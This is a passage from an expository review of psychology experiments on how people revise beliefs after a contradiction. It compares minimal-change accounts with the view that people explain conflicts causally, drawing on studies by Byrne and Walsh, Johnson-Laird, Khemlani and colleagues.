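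Without the contradiction, 19 students favoured the fact, 4 favoured the rule and 9 had no preference. With it, 9 favoured the fact, 17 favoured the rule and 6 had no preference. The majority for the rule was small, but a new group of 32 students also favoured the rule after a contradiction. The reversal was clearer in a third experiment, which replaced the rule with a compound statement that one thing or another was true, but not both. Of the 54 students in the analysis, 42 favoured the simple statement before the contradiction and 4 favoured the compound one. Afterwards, 11 favoured the simple statement and 34 favoured the compound one.

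These results are compatible with Politzer and Carles's. People are more likely to give up an implausible rule than a plausible one, but we cannot predict whether someone will give up a rule or a fact just from knowing that they find the rule less believable.

Hasson and Johnson-Laird's second experiment suggests why people sometimes keep the rule and sometimes give it up. Students explained their choices, and in 47% of cases they reasoned from the contradicting information. Most often they combined it with the rule, reasoning for example that the helium isn't liquid, so the experiment can't have followed the procedure. In the other 53% they relied on general knowledge or on the meaning of the statements, for example by objecting that a turbine in one of the rules was spinning too fast. When students reasoned from the contradicting information, they strongly favoured keeping the rule, with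 an average bias of 2.09 (zero means no preference), compared with 0.02 when they relied on knowledge or meaning.

Part of this difference is true by definition, because anyone who uses the rule to show that the fact is false has kept the rule. The students were also justifying a choice when they gave their explanations, so the explanations may not describe how they made it.

A defender of entrenchment could reply that entrenchment is unwillingness to give up a belief, not confidence in it. Hasson and Johnson-Laird answer that someone would then have to work out how the two are related. Until researchers can measure unwillingness separately from people's choices, the claim that people give up their least entrenched belief fits any choice they make.

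The results are also puzzling because earlier studies had found that people give up the rule after a contradiction. Hasson and Johnson-Laird point out that in those studies the new information always contradicted the earlier statements, so participants could choose a statement to drop without working out whether there was a conflict. This may explain the different results, but Hasson and Johnson-Laird did not compare the two procedures directly.

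Another possible explanation for the earlier results, that people reject whatever they read first, looks unlikely. Hasson and Johnson-Laird found that students favoured the rule more when it came first (an average bias of 0.61) than when it came second (0.12). On modus ponens problems with the fact first, they even slightly favoured the fact. No measure of minimal change predicts this effect of order, because the order in which two people speak doesn't affect how many beliefs one would lose by rejecting what either of them said.

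### The inference that the new information contradicts

Which inference people made before the contradiction might also matter. Byrne and Walsh had their students draw a conclusion themselves before reading information that contradicted it. One group read ordinary rules, such as "If the ancient ruin was inhabited by Pings, then it had a force field". The other read counterfactual versions, which said that if Pings had inhabited the ruin, it would have had a force field. The table gives the percentage of answers that revised each statement.

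| | Revised the rule | Revised the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule, modus ponens | 33 | 41 |
| Ordinary rule, modus tollens | 54 | 18 |
| Counterfactual rule, modus ponens | 16 | 53 |
| Counterfactual rule, modus tollens | 38 | 13 |

For ordinary rules, students' overall preference for revising the rule was not significant (p = .093). But they revised the rule significantly more often after modus tollens (p = .05) and the fact significantly more often after modus ponens (p = .03). They also revised counterfactual rules less often than ordinary ones (27% against 44%).

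Byrne and Walsh explain the effect of the inference with the theory of mental models, according to which people reason by imagining the possibilities that a statement allows. When Anna hears that people who follow the diet lose weight, she first imagines John following it and losing weight, which is enough for modus ponens, and leaves the other possibilities vague.

Modus tollens takes more work. To get from "John did not lose weight" to "John did not follow the diet", Anna has to spell out all the possibilities the rule allows and eliminate those in which he lost weight. This leaves only the possibility that he neither followed the diet nor lost weight.

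Now suppose she discovers that her conclusion was wrong. If she used modus ponens, she learns that John did not lose weight. She can then spell out the possibilities for the first time, and one of them fits: he didn't follow the diet either. So she keeps the rule and gives up her belief that he followed the diet. If she used modus tollens, she learns that John did follow the diet. She has already spelled out the possibilities and kept only one, which does not fit what she has learned, so she gives up the rule.

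This works only if Anna does not return to possibilities she has eliminated. If she did, she would find one in which John followed the diet and lost weight. It fits both the rule and the news, so she could give up the fact instead. Byrne and Walsh's experiment did not measure whether people return to eliminated possibilities.

Hasson and Johnson-Laird derive the opposite prediction from the same theory. On their account, people compare the new fact with the first possibility they imagined. People tend to give up the rule after modus ponens because "John did not lose weight" conflicts with that possibility, and they tend to keep the rule after modus tollens because "John followed the diet" matches it. Since the theory can accommodate either result, finding one of them gives it little support.

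The results are also unsettled. Dieussaert and Schaeken (2005) report in their review, *Reasoning from Inconsistency*, that most studies found people revised the rule more often after modus ponens, the reverse of Byrne and Walsh's pattern. Rates of revising the rule ranged from 3% to 84%. Dieussaert and Schaeken knew of no theory that explained the conflict, but they mention two experiments by Verhaert in which the direction of the difference depended on the kind of rule.

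### Generalizations people already believe

Participants have no beliefs about Pings before an experiment. Revlin, Calvillo and Ballard (2005) argue in *Counterfactual Reasoning* that people are much more protective of generalizations they have held for a long time, such as "All lions are mammals". In earlier experiments that they summarize, participants kept such generalizations in 91% of answers on modus tollens problems and 61% on modus ponens problems.

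Swan, Chambers and Revlin (2013), in *Scope of Real Beliefs in Belief Revision*, gave 77 students in California problems in modus tollens and modus ponens versions. In their modus tollens example, all whales are mammals and a creature is not a mammal, so it is not a whale. Participants then had to assume that it is a whale and cross out the statements that conflicted with this. In the modus ponens version, they started with a whale and had to assume that it is not a mammal. They kept the generalization in 84% of answers to modus tollens problems and 54% of answers to modus ponens problems.

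In this task, unlike the others, participants only supposed that the creature was a whale, contrary to what they had just read. Someone asked to suppose that a trout is a whale will imagine it as a mammal and has no reason to wonder whether some whales are not mammals. A biologist who discovered a whale that was not a mammal might react differently. The preference for keeping generalizations may therefore come partly from the task and not only from how firmly people hold them.

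Swan and colleagues also tested the effect of a generalization's breadth, using a separate group of 91 students' estimates of how many individual cases it covers. This is close to the number of conclusions lost by giving it up. If people try to lose as few conclusions as possible, they should be most reluctant to give up the broadest generalizations. They were on modus tollens problems, where breadth accounted for 80% of the variation between the 12 statements. On modus ponens problems, people tended to be less reluctant to give up broader generalizations, though this was not quite significant (p = .06). Giving up "all whales are mammals" loses the same number of conclusions in both types of problem, so a wish to save conclusions cannot explain why people protected it in only one of them.

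Swan and colleagues argue that their results count against the idea that people resolve contradictions by thinking of disabling conditions. If people did, they argue, they should mostly reject the generalization, and equally often in both kinds of problem. But their materials are a poor test of this idea. Being wet can stop a match from lighting, but nothing comparable can stop a whale from being a mammal. In their last experiment, some of the generalizations did not conflict with the assumption. For example, if 5 bees out of 104 insects in a hive have wings, finding a bee without them is no surprise.

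People can also be reluctant to give up invented generalizations. Revlin and colleagues had 84 students read short stories about rival kings or a Wild West town and gave them problems about rules from the stories, such as that all of King William's knights have swords. Students kept the rule in about 79% of answers on modus tollens problems and 57% on modus ponens problems. Earlier studies with unconnected invented rules had found lower rates, from 42% to 70% on modus tollens problems and from 25% to 47% on modus ponens problems. Revlin and colleagues conclude that people treat a rule as a real belief once it is part of a connected story. But they did not test a group that read the same rules without the story, so other differences between the studies could explain the higher rates.

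Promises are at the other extreme. One of Elio's rules was that if Jeremy mows the Robinsons' lawn, they will pay him $15. When people learned that someone had kept their side of a bargain like this without receiving the reward, they rated the promise at 3.3 out of 7 and the fact at 4.8. In a forced-choice version, 52% rejected the promise and kept the fact, while 25% did the opposite. Promises were also rated lowest before any contradiction (4.3), so their low believability could explain much of this. Causal rules with few disabling conditions mostly held up better than the facts.

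Elio suggests that people consider the different ways the contradiction could have come about and judge which is most likely. Many things can prevent a payment, so the promise is more likely to be wrong than the fact. When little could stop a rule from working, the fact is more likely to be wrong. This is close to the explanatory hypothesis, although Elio did not ask anyone for an explanation.

The next table shows how often participants in five of these studies revised the rule, either alone or along with the fact. The answer options differed between studies, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

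| Study and material | After modus ponens | After modus tollens |
|---|---|---|
| Elio and Pelletier, alien stories | 86% | 83% |
| Politzer and Carles, alien planet | 65% | 77% |
| Byrne and Walsh, alien planet, ordinary rules | 33% | 54% |
| Revlin and colleagues, connected stories | 43% | 21% |
| Swan and colleagues, familiar generalizations | 46% | 16% |

People show no general preference for keeping or giving up the rule, so a theory of minimal change has none to explain. They are most likely to revise a rule they already found implausible, or one about an unfamiliar world that they have no reason to care about. They tend to keep rules that seem like laws of nature, and rules they have just used to work out that the fact must be false. The contradicted inference affects the choice in many studies, but the direction of the effect varies too much to support a prediction. A minimalist can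 accept most of this by saying that people entrench some rules more than others. The reversal that Hasson and Johnson-Laird found is harder to explain this way, because the ranking people give before a contradiction differs from the one they act on afterwards.

### Reinterpreting a rule instead of rejecting it

All these percentages combine different ways of revising the rule. The students in Byrne and Walsh's experiment mostly reinterpreted the rule instead of rejecting it. For example, some wrote that not all A's do B, and others that something else had affected B.

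The size of this change depends on the new interpretation. Suppose again that Anna knows nine other people on the diet, six of whom exercise. She has learned, and accepts, that John followed the diet and did not lose weight. The table compares rejecting the rule with three ways of reinterpreting it.

| What Anna does with the rule | Conclusions about the nine that lose support | Explicit beliefs added or given up |
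|---|---|---|
| Rejects it | 9 | 3 |
| Decides that the diet works for everyone except John | 0 | 4 |
| Decides that the diet works only for people who exercise | 3 | 4 |
| Decides that nobody loses weight without the diet, but that it is not always enough | 9 | 4 |

Making an exception for John loses no conclusions, while rejecting the rule loses many. Yet rejecting the rule changes the fewest explicit beliefs of the four revisions, because each of the others replaces a belief with a new one. If Anna also infers that John does not exercise, the count in the third row rises to five. Counting the changed truth values in a model of John's situation does not distinguish the four, since in every case only his weight loss has changed from true to false.

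The last row shows a reading that Byrne and Walsh think may be common in everyday reasoning, in which the diet becomes necessary for losing weight but is no longer sufficient. Anna can no longer predict that any of the nine will lose weight, but she can now conclude that anyone who has lost weight must have followed the diet, which the original rule did not imply. The idea of minimal change doesn't include a way to weigh the conclusions she lost against those she gained.

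Doubt is also hard to count. In Politzer and Carles's experiment with everyday rules, students who questioned a plausible rule were more than twice as likely to doubt it as to call it false. If Anna decides that the diet works for most people, she still expects each of the nine to lose weight, but less confidently. Whether these nine slight losses of confidence add up to a larger change than completely giving up one fact depends on how much each loss counts, and a tally of beliefs kept and dropped doesn't include them.

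It isn't always clear whether an answer revises the rule or the fact. Byrne and Walsh give the example of someone who believes that if water was thrown on the campfire, it went out. The fire did not go out, so this person infers that nobody threw water on it, and then learns that somebody did. They might respond that there was not enough water. One researcher could score this as a revision of the rule, which now applies only when there is enough water. Another could say that the person meant this all along, and has dropped only the contradicted conclusion and added an explanation.

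## Experiments in which people preferred a causal explanation to a smaller repair

Someone who says there was not enough water to put out the campfire has added a belief that explains why the fire kept burning. People cannot give such answers in puzzles that only ask which statement to give up. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and several collaborators have studied these answers since the early 2000s, and much of the evidence for the explanatory hypothesis comes from this group.

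### A theory in three steps

In *Reasoning from Inconsistency to Consistency* (2004), Johnson-Laird, Girotto and Legrenzi propose that people detect a conflict, retract a statement, and use what they know about causes to explain how the conflict arose. In one of the group's problems, for example, the rule is that a gun fired if anyone pulled its trigger. Somebody did pull it, but the gun didn't fire.

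According to the theory, people detect a conflict by trying to imagine a single situation in which every statement is true. When you hear the rule, you imagine someone pulling the trigger and the gun firing. This fits the fact that someone pulled the trigger, but not the news that the gun didn't fire, so you look for another situation. The rule also allows one in which nobody pulled the trigger and the gun didn't fire, but that contradicts the fact. You can't find a situation that fits all three statements, so you conclude that they are inconsistent.

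If people check consistency by imagining a situation that fits every statement, they should be more accurate when the first situation they imagine works than when they have to find another. Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto report two tests of this prediction in *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies*. In one, 522 of the best high school graduates in Italy judged whether three sentences could all be true. They were 15 percentage points more accurate on problems built from "if" sentences, where the first situation was enough, than on matching problems built from "or" sentences, where they needed to find another.

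"If" and "or" differ in other ways, so the other test used the same kinds of sentence throughout. One problem said that a chair is saleable if and only if it is elegant, that it is elegant if and only if it is stable, and that it is saleable or stable or both. Another replaced the first two sentences with "unsaleable if and only if inelegant" and "inelegant if and only if unstable". These mean the same thing, but they lead people to first imagine a chair with none of the three qualities, which the last sentence rules out. Participants answered correctly 97% of the time when the situation suggested by the wording fit all three sentences, and 39% of the time when it did not.

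People also miss some contradictions. Suppose exactly one of two claims about a tray is true: that it is portable, or that it is not both beautiful and heavy. Could the tray be portable and not beautiful? The theory predicts people will say yes, because they imagine a portable tray and forget that the other claim must then be false, which would make the tray both beautiful and heavy. Participants correctly answered 27% of problems with this kind of trap, compared with 86% of similar problems without it.

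These results support the theory's account of how people notice a conflict, but they are not evidence about how people resolve one. They are therefore all compatible with the view that people revise their beliefs minimally.

In the theory, people next choose which statement to retract. If one is especially doubtful, or contradicts the new information by itself, they retract that one. Neither the rule nor the fact about the gun contradicts the new information by itself. In such cases, under what Johnson-Laird, Girotto and Legrenzi call the mismatch principle, people retract the statement whose mental models all conflict with the new information or fail to represent it.

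Dieussaert and Schaeken's reasoning about a problem with the same structure can be applied to the gun. The rule makes you imagine the gun firing, which conflicts with the news, so you retract the rule. But if you have already spelled out every situation the rule allows, one of them includes a gun that did not fire. The rule then matches the news, but the fact doesn't, because it only makes you imagine someone pulling the trigger, so you retract the fact.

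The principle as stated does not settle the first case. The rule conflicts with the news, but the fact also fails to represent it, so the prediction that people will reject the rule depends on treating a conflict as worse than an omission. The prediction also changes with the situations a person has in mind, which is how the theory can accommodate the conflicting results for modus ponens and modus tollens.

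Up to this point, the theory fits with minimalism, because the reasoner has retracted only one statement, which is all that consistency requires. The theory departs from minimalism in the last step, when people draw on their knowledge of causes. You know that someone can empty a gun, and that a gun without bullets does not fire. This knowledge also takes the form of imagined situations, and Dieussaert and Schaeken report that it takes precedence when it conflicts with the situations suggested by a statement. You can now imagine that someone emptied the gun, so it had no bullets in the chamber and did not fire when someone pulled the trigger. You still accept the rule, but only for loaded guns.

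As Dieussaert and Schaeken describe the theory, people explain a conflict only after they have rejected a statement. This order makes the theory harder to use as support for the explanatory hypothesis. If people have already rejected the rule because of a mismatch, an explanation can supply a reason for the rejection or soften it, but it can't guide the choice of what to reject. Johnson-Laird and Sangeet Khemlani, a cognitive scientist, later argued for the opposite order, in which people explain the conflict first and revise their beliefs as a result.

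The theory's last step, creating an explanation, was the least developed. A computer program implements the theory, but Johnson-Laird and colleagues called the way people create explanations "a mystery" in their other article on inconsistency from the same year.

### A cause together with its effect

Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Mental models and human reasoning*, uses the gun problem as an example of how people resolve inconsistencies. When researchers asked people why the gun did not fire, they typically answered that someone had emptied it and there were no bullets in the chamber. This answer adds two new beliefs, a cause and its effect, even though the effect alone would explain why the gun did not fire.

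Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird (2005), in *The evaluation of diagnostic explanations for inconsistencies*, argue that people consider a chain of cause and effect the ideal explanation. In two experiments, participants rated a cause and its effect together as a more probable explanation than the cause alone, and the cause alone as more probable than the effect alone. Johnson-Laird also reports a study in which more than 500 high-achieving Italian school graduates ranked the cause and effect together as the most probable explanation.

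These ratings break a law of probability. Every case in which someone emptied the gun and there were no bullets is also a case in which there were no bullets, so the combination cannot be more probable than either of its parts:

P(cause and effect) ≤ P(cause) and P(cause and effect) ≤ P(effect)

Judging a combination to be more probable than one of its parts is known as the conjunction fallacy. In the gun problem, the rest of the order is wrong too. Suppose that 100 guns failed to fire because someone had emptied 40, nobody had ever loaded another 20, and the other 40 were loaded but jammed. Then 60 guns had no bullets, which is the effect, and someone had emptied 40, which is the cause. If emptying a gun always removes the bullets, the combination is also true of 40. The effect alone is therefore the most probable of the three, but people tend to put it last.

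Participants may have misunderstood the short answers, but that can't account for the whole order of their ratings. Someone who sees "there were no bullets" next to "someone emptied the gun and there were no bullets" might take the shorter answer to mean that there were no bullets and nobody had emptied the gun. That is true of only 20 of the 100 guns, so rating the combination higher would be correct. But the same reading would turn the cause alone into "someone emptied the gun, but there were still bullets in it", which is true of none of the guns. Participants should then have rated the cause lowest, but they rated it above the effect.

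More likely, people judged how well each answer explained what happened. "There were no bullets" leaves them wondering why not, and the full answer explains it. If so, the ratings show which explanations people find satisfying but are a poor guide to what they believe. A participant can rate an explanation the most probable on the list without believing that anyone emptied the gun.

Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird conclude that people violate both minimal change and the laws of probability. The first conclusion depends on how minimal change is defined. The answer that combines cause and effect adds two beliefs, but it also provides two explanations, since someone emptying the gun explains the missing bullets, and the missing bullets explain why it did not fire. This answer would pass even the strict rule, which Harman and colleagues considered and rejected, that new beliefs must never outnumber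 new explanations. The cause, the effect and the combination are also all additions, so comparing them shows how much people like to add, but not whether they would rather explain a conflict than simply drop a statement.

### The viper problem

To find out whether people explain conflicts without being told to, researchers have to avoid asking "why?". Another of the group's problems shows how much this question can influence the answers. The group told people that if a pilot falls from a plane without a parachute, the pilot dies, but that this pilot did not die, and then asked them why not.

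Some participants drew the obvious conclusion, that the pilot did not fall from a plane without a parachute. Others wrote that the pilot fell into deep snow, or that the plane was on the ground and the pilot didn't fall far. These answers make exceptions to a rule that nothing had contradicted, which no version of minimal change requires. But the wording "why not?" suggests that the pilot would be expected to die, which encourages people to assume that there was a fall.

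In *Domino effects in causal contradictions*, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird describe an experiment they published in 2011 that used a more neutral question, "What follows?" Participants first read that if a viper bites someone, that person dies, and that a viper bit someone who did not die. Many answered with an explanation, such as that the person had received an antidote. Participants were less likely to simply deny one of the statements. When they could compare the four answers in the table, they chose explanations over denials.

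| | Explanation | Simple denial |
|---|---|---|
| Revises the rule | The person received an antidote | A viper's bite is not always deadly |
| Revises the fact | The person was wearing heavy clothing | The viper did not bite the person |

Each statement could be revised with either an explanation or a denial, so people who simply preferred to revise the rule could have chosen either one. The heavy clothing is harder to classify. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird count it as revising the fact, presumably because the fangs did not get through. But if the fangs did get through and the clothing absorbed some of the venom, the clothing is a disabling condition for the rule, like the antidote.

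A more serious problem is that neither denial is a good answer to "What follows?" If a viper bit someone who survived, then a viper's bite is not always deadly, but this may have seemed too obvious to mention to participants who had just read those facts. The other denial rejects something the experimenters had just told them.

Johnson-Laird's own theory predicts that people will avoid obvious answers, because they try to draw conclusions that are new as well as true (Johnson-Laird and Khemlani, 2014, *Toward a Unified Theory of Reasoning*). A participant who answers that the person received an antidote may have accepted the smaller repair, that some people survive viper bites, and then given a more interesting answer. The experiment therefore shows that people go beyond the smaller repair, without showing that they reject it.

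The contradiction itself seems to prompt explanations. In a later study by the same researchers, both versions of one problem gave the rule that regular aerobic exercise strengthens the heart and said that a woman exercised regularly. When her heart also became stronger, people often answered that nothing followed, but when it did not, they often came up with an explanation, such as a health condition.

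Another group's research on young children supports the same conclusion. In *Inconsistency With Prior Knowledge Triggers Children's Causal Explanatory Reasoning*, Legare, Gelman and Wellman showed 80 preschool children, across two studies, one event that fitted what they already knew and another that did not. The children could explain either event or both, and they were especially likely to explain the inconsistent one.

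Whether people prefer explanations to denials is less certain. Kelly and Khemlani (2021), in *Temporal explanations help resolve temporal conflicts*, tested this with conflicts about time. In one problem, a blood drive was open from 9am to 4pm, Trisha arrived at 5pm, and she gave blood there. The 45 participants in the first experiment wrote down what followed, if anything. They gave an explanation on 75% of inconsistent problems and 4% of consistent ones, but they denied a statement almost as often, on 67% of inconsistent problems.

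These figures add up to more than 100% because many answers both gave an explanation and denied a statement. For example, someone who writes that the blood drive stayed open later that day denies the closing time and says what happened instead. At least 42% of the answers to inconsistent problems must have done both.

In the other two experiments, participants had to choose between an explanation, a denial and "nothing follows". The table shows their choices on the inconsistent problems.

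| | Explanation | Denial | Nothing follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 (50 people): the denial rejects the newly discovered fact | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Experiment 3 (49 people): both answers revise the time of the event | 37% | 50% | 13% |

In the second experiment, a typical denial was that Ruthie did not attend the concert, which contradicted what the problem had just presented as a discovery. The explanation, that the concert started two hours late, was consistent with that discovery. In the third experiment, the two kinds of answer no longer differed in this way. For a pottery class that was due to end at 8pm, participants could choose between "The class did not end at 8pm on Thursday" and the explanation that the teacher was late and had delayed the start. The large preference for explanations disappeared, and slightly more people chose the denial, though the difference was not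 significant (p = .083).

Kelly and Khemlani conclude that the earlier preference may have been due to which statements the answers revised. The comparison in their third experiment is also biased, because the denial is true whatever made the class run late, while the explanation commits people to one particular reason. People may also treat timetables differently from viper bites, since they seldom give plain denials when the conflict concerns causes. Even so, the size of the preference for explanations clearly depends on which alternative researchers offer.

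### Adding a belief and giving one up

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird treat the antidote as a departure from minimal change because it adds something that was not in the problem. They distinguish this from rejecting more beliefs than necessary, which they tested later with chains of events. Minimalists have mostly argued against unnecessary rejection. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird quote a 1982 example from Gärdenfors, in which someone believes that everyone in a bank after four o'clock was an employee and that all employees are honest, then learns that someone stole money there during that time. Gärdenfors says that giving up both beliefs would be irrational because it would lose information unnecessarily. This objection does not apply to someone who concludes that one employee was dishonest and had gambling debts, because that person has given up only one of the two beliefs.

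Johnson-Laird and Khemlani measure information by the number of possibilities a belief rules out, which gives one way to compare the two kinds of change. In the viper problem, the viper did or didn't bite the person, the person did or didn't die, and they did or didn't receive an antidote, which makes eight possibilities. Someone who knows about the bite and expects the person to die has ruled out six, leaving open only whether the person received an antidote. If they then learn that the person survived and decide that viper bites are not always deadly, they still rule out six. If they instead conclude that the person received an antidote, they rule out seven. By this measure, the explanation adds information, so it isn't excessive for a minimalist whose only aim is to avoid losing information.

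It is also hard to say what counts as an addition. Suppose you have long believed that nobody survives a viper bite without an antidote, and you hear that someone has been bitten. You expect them to die, but you also believe that if they survive, they must have received an antidote. When you learn that they survived, it follows from this earlier belief that they received one. AGM allows this revision, provided you hold the earlier belief firmly enough. The inference has the same logical form as the one that led Anna to believe it had snowed in Lima, but here there is a good reason for the belief that leads to the conclusion.

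Some apparent additions may therefore be conclusions that participants drew from beliefs they already held. But most people know of several ways to survive a snakebite, so their knowledge supports only the conclusion that something interfered with the venom. Participants who chose the antidote in particular still went beyond the evidence.

Adding a belief carries the risk of accepting something false. If you only stop believing that viper bites are always deadly, you may fail to believe something true, but you have not accepted anything false. If you decide instead that the person received an antidote, you may well be wrong. The risk grows with each detail, so preferring a cause together with its effect is a more worrying departure from minimal revision than explaining at all. Someone who adds the cause to make a better story feels more confident while becoming more likely to hold a false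 belief.

Unlike a smaller repair, an explanation can guide action. Johnson-Laird gives the example of waiting outside a café for a friend who has gone to fetch the car and should be back in ten minutes. After 20 minutes, you can restore consistency by giving up the belief that he would be back in ten, but that does not help you decide whether to keep waiting. If you think the car would not start, you might walk over to help, and if you think he is stuck in traffic, you might order another coffee. An explanation that leads to the right action can be worth some risk of error, but a measure that only counts changes in belief leaves out this benefit.

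The experiments on added content leave open whether explanations also make people abandon beliefs they could have kept, which Walsh and Johnson-Laird tested directly.

### What people do after explaining a conflict

If people explain a conflict first and revise their beliefs as a result, having an explanation ready should make revision faster. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird tested this in two experiments in *Cognitive changes from explanations* (2013). People who had an explanation in mind were quicker to modify inconsistent statements to make them consistent.

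An explanation often points directly to a revision. Someone who has decided that a health condition kept the woman's heart from getting stronger can change the rule to say that exercise strengthens the heart of anyone without such a condition. Someone who has no explanation still has to work out which statement to change and how.

But explaining a conflict could speed up revision even if people don't usually do it, so the result does not prove that people normally explain before they revise. People who have explained a conflict have also had more time to think about the sentences, so the fairest comparison is with people who have spent as long doing something else with the same sentences. Faster revision also doesn't mean less work overall, because coming up with the explanation takes time.

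*Hidden conflicts* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) reports that people find an inconsistency harder to detect once they have explained it. The first of its five studies established the effect, and another ruled out the possibility that participants were only responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. In two more, control groups saw the same kind of material but judged or justified which event was more surprising instead of explaining the inconsistency. These groups did not show the effect, so it does not come merely from spending longer on the sentences. In the final study, each participant completed all the conditions, which rules out differences between groups of people as the cause. In all five studies, participants in the control conditions could detect comparable inconsistencies.

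Khemlani and Johnson-Laird suggest that explaining leads people to treat the rule as true by default, meaning that it holds unless something interferes. "A person bitten by a viper dies" would then mean that such a person normally dies, which is consistent with someone surviving because they received an antidote. Under this reading, a participant would be right to say that the rule and the statement that someone survived a bite can both be true, even though they contradict each other if the rule is taken literally.

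On this interpretation, participants find the conflict harder to detect because they have revised the rule, weakening it without saying so and perhaps without noticing. Byrne and Walsh's students stated such changes openly, but someone who has explained a conflict may still repeat the rule in its original words.

Logically, explaining cannot replace revising, because adding a belief never makes an inconsistent set of beliefs consistent. If every viper bite is deadly, without exception, then one survivor refutes the rule whether or not there was an antidote. An explanation resolves the conflict only if the person also changes the rule, the fact or their understanding of one of them. Minimalists are right that something has to change, but an explanation can make the change easy to overlook.

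Preferring an explanation to a smaller repair does little harm in ordinary conversation, since people seldom mean their rules to be free of exceptions. *Explanatory reasoning*, the research group's summary, describes the habit as practical for making sense of generalizations but also as a source of striking mistakes, because a plausible explanation can hide an inconsistency even when it is false. Johnson-Laird and colleagues mention the engineers at Chernobyl, who did not believe that the reactor had been destroyed even when firefighters showed them chunks of graphite from inside it. Anyone who found an innocent explanation for the graphite could have kept believing that the reactor was intact.

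They also mention a cult whose leader had predicted the end of the world. When the day passed, the members reasoned that their own pious efforts had prevented it. They had to accept that the world did not end, but they could avoid concluding that the leader was a false prophet. In their explanation, their efforts were a disabling condition, like the antidote, without which the prediction would have come true.

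Researchers can ask about the next case to tell whether people have revised a rule or only explained away one exception. Someone who has revised the rule about vipers should expect another victim to survive if an antidote is available, whereas someone who has only explained away the first survivor will still expect the next victim to die, even with an antidote.

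## Walsh and Johnson-Laird's test of minimalism against explanation

Clare Walsh, who had run the Dublin experiment with Byrne, published four experiments with Philip Johnson-Laird in 2009. The experiments used cases where minimalism and the explanatory hypothesis predict different answers. The example of John's diet comes from one of their problems. One speaker says that if you follow this diet, you lose weight. A second says that if you follow it, you have a good supply of iron. A third says that John followed it. In fact, John did not lose weight.

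Walsh and Johnson-Laird measure the size of a change by counting the beliefs revised. Like Elio and Pelletier, they treat giving up the fact as a smaller change than giving up a rule. They accept that some minimalists will find this simplistic, but say they know of no other measure that researchers could readily test. By this measure, a minimalist should change only one belief, deciding that John did not follow the diet. Someone who has already concluded that John has enough iron should keep that belief.

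Walsh and Johnson-Laird expected people to question the rule instead, because almost every rule about daily life has disabling conditions. They considered it arbitrary to deny that John followed the diet without a particular reason to doubt it. People remember some disabling conditions, such as a drink having too little sugar to give you energy, and can make up others, such as a sleeping pill that cancels the effect of the sugar.

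### Explaining one failure or two

The first experiment tested 20 volunteers who worked for the Educational Testing Service in Princeton. Each explained 12 contradictions of three kinds, four of each kind. The first kind had only one rule, such as the one about weight. The second had two rules, and the new information contradicted what one of them implied, as in John's case. The third also had two rules, but the new information contradicted what both implied. For example, John did not lose weight and did not have a good supply of iron. Every problem ended with the question "Why?"

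According to minimalism, people should mostly reject the fact in their explanations, and how often they do so should depend on what they would lose by keeping or rejecting it. When both results fail to appear, keeping the fact means giving up two rules, so people should reject it most often. When only the weight loss fails to appear, the fact is still useful for inferring that John has enough iron, so people should reject it least often. In problems with one rule, the rate of rejection should fall in between.

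The explanatory hypothesis predicts that people will mostly revise the rule, but less often when both results fail to appear, because it is hard to think of an explanation for two failures. The table shows the percentage of explanations that implied each revision.

| Problem | Revised the rule | Revised the fact |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | 72 | 14 |
| Two rules, one contradicted | 78 | 15 |
| Two rules, both contradicted | 63 | 30 |

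Of the 20 participants, 17 revised rules more often than facts and 2 did the opposite. Participants simply denied a rule in only 5% of all explanations. They described a disabling condition in 35%, and in 27% they said that a cause, such as the diet, is not always enough to produce the result.

Participants clearly preferred to revise rules, which goes against minimalism as Walsh and Johnson-Laird measure it. But they used the scoring scheme from Byrne and Walsh's experiment, which counts every disabling condition as a revision of the rule, even if the participant gives up few conclusions about other people. Walsh and Johnson-Laird also prompted participants for an explanation by asking "Why?", so the answers cannot show that people look for one unprompted.

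The differences between the three kinds of problem are weaker evidence. Both views predict that people will reject the fact most often when both results fail to appear. Only minimalism predicts that they will reject it less often with two rules and one contradiction than with a single rule, and they rejected it almost equally often in these cases (15% and 14%). However, 14% of 80 answers is only about 11, which leaves little room for a lower figure.

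Ordinary reasoning about probability would also lead people to doubt the fact more after two failures. Imagine 110 people who say they are on the diet, of whom 100 really are. Of these 100, 20 lose no weight and 20 get too little iron, with 4 in both groups. The 10 who are not on the diet neither lose weight nor get enough iron. If you know only that someone has not lost weight, the chance that they are not on the diet is 10 in 30. If you know that they also lack iron, it rises to 10 in 14. Someone could reason this way without caring whether a revision is small or explains anything.

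### Does John still have enough iron?

In the next two experiments, Walsh and Johnson-Laird asked participants about the related belief. In the second experiment, 31 Princeton students read problems containing two rules and new information that contradicted one of them. On half of the problems, the students explained the contradiction and then answered a question such as "Did John have a good supply of iron?" On the other half, they answered only the question.

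A minimalist who accepts the coherence theory should still believe that John has enough iron, even after giving up the fact that supported this belief. Under the explanatory hypothesis, whether people keep the belief should depend on their explanation. People who explain the missing weight loss with a disabling condition still believe that John followed the diet, so they should usually accept that he has enough iron, unless the condition would also interfere with his iron. People who decide that he did not follow the diet have no explanation for why he would have enough iron, so they should stop believing it.

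But the students may never have concluded that John had enough iron, in which case saying no would not mean giving up a belief. In their third experiment, Walsh and Johnson-Laird therefore had participants read the two rules and the fact and write down what followed before they saw the new information. Participants then turned the page, read the new information, explained it, and said whether the other rule's consequence still followed. The new information contradicted one of the rules' consequences in eight of the 12 problems and confirmed one in the other four. Walsh and Johnson-Laird tested 40 students at the University of Plymouth and excluded three who had not followed the instructions.

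The table shows how answers about the related belief varied with the explanation, as percentages of all answers that followed a contradiction and an explanation. Walsh and Johnson-Laird could not classify the explanation in the remaining 2% of cases in each experiment.

| Does the related belief still hold? | Exp. 2, revised the rule | Exp. 2, revised the fact | Exp. 3, revised the rule | Exp. 3, revised the fact |
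|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 27 | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| Maybe | 27 | 10 | 25 | 7 |
| No | 4 | 26 | 12 | 39 |

Altogether, participants denied the related belief in 30% of answers in the second experiment and 51% in the third, but in only 1% when the new information confirmed a consequence. The contradiction therefore caused the denials. It is also hard to argue that participants in the third experiment had no belief to give up, because they had just written down what followed from the rules and the fact. Byrne and Walsh gave students a similar instruction with a single rule, and everyone who read ordinary if-then rules drew the modus ponens conclusion.

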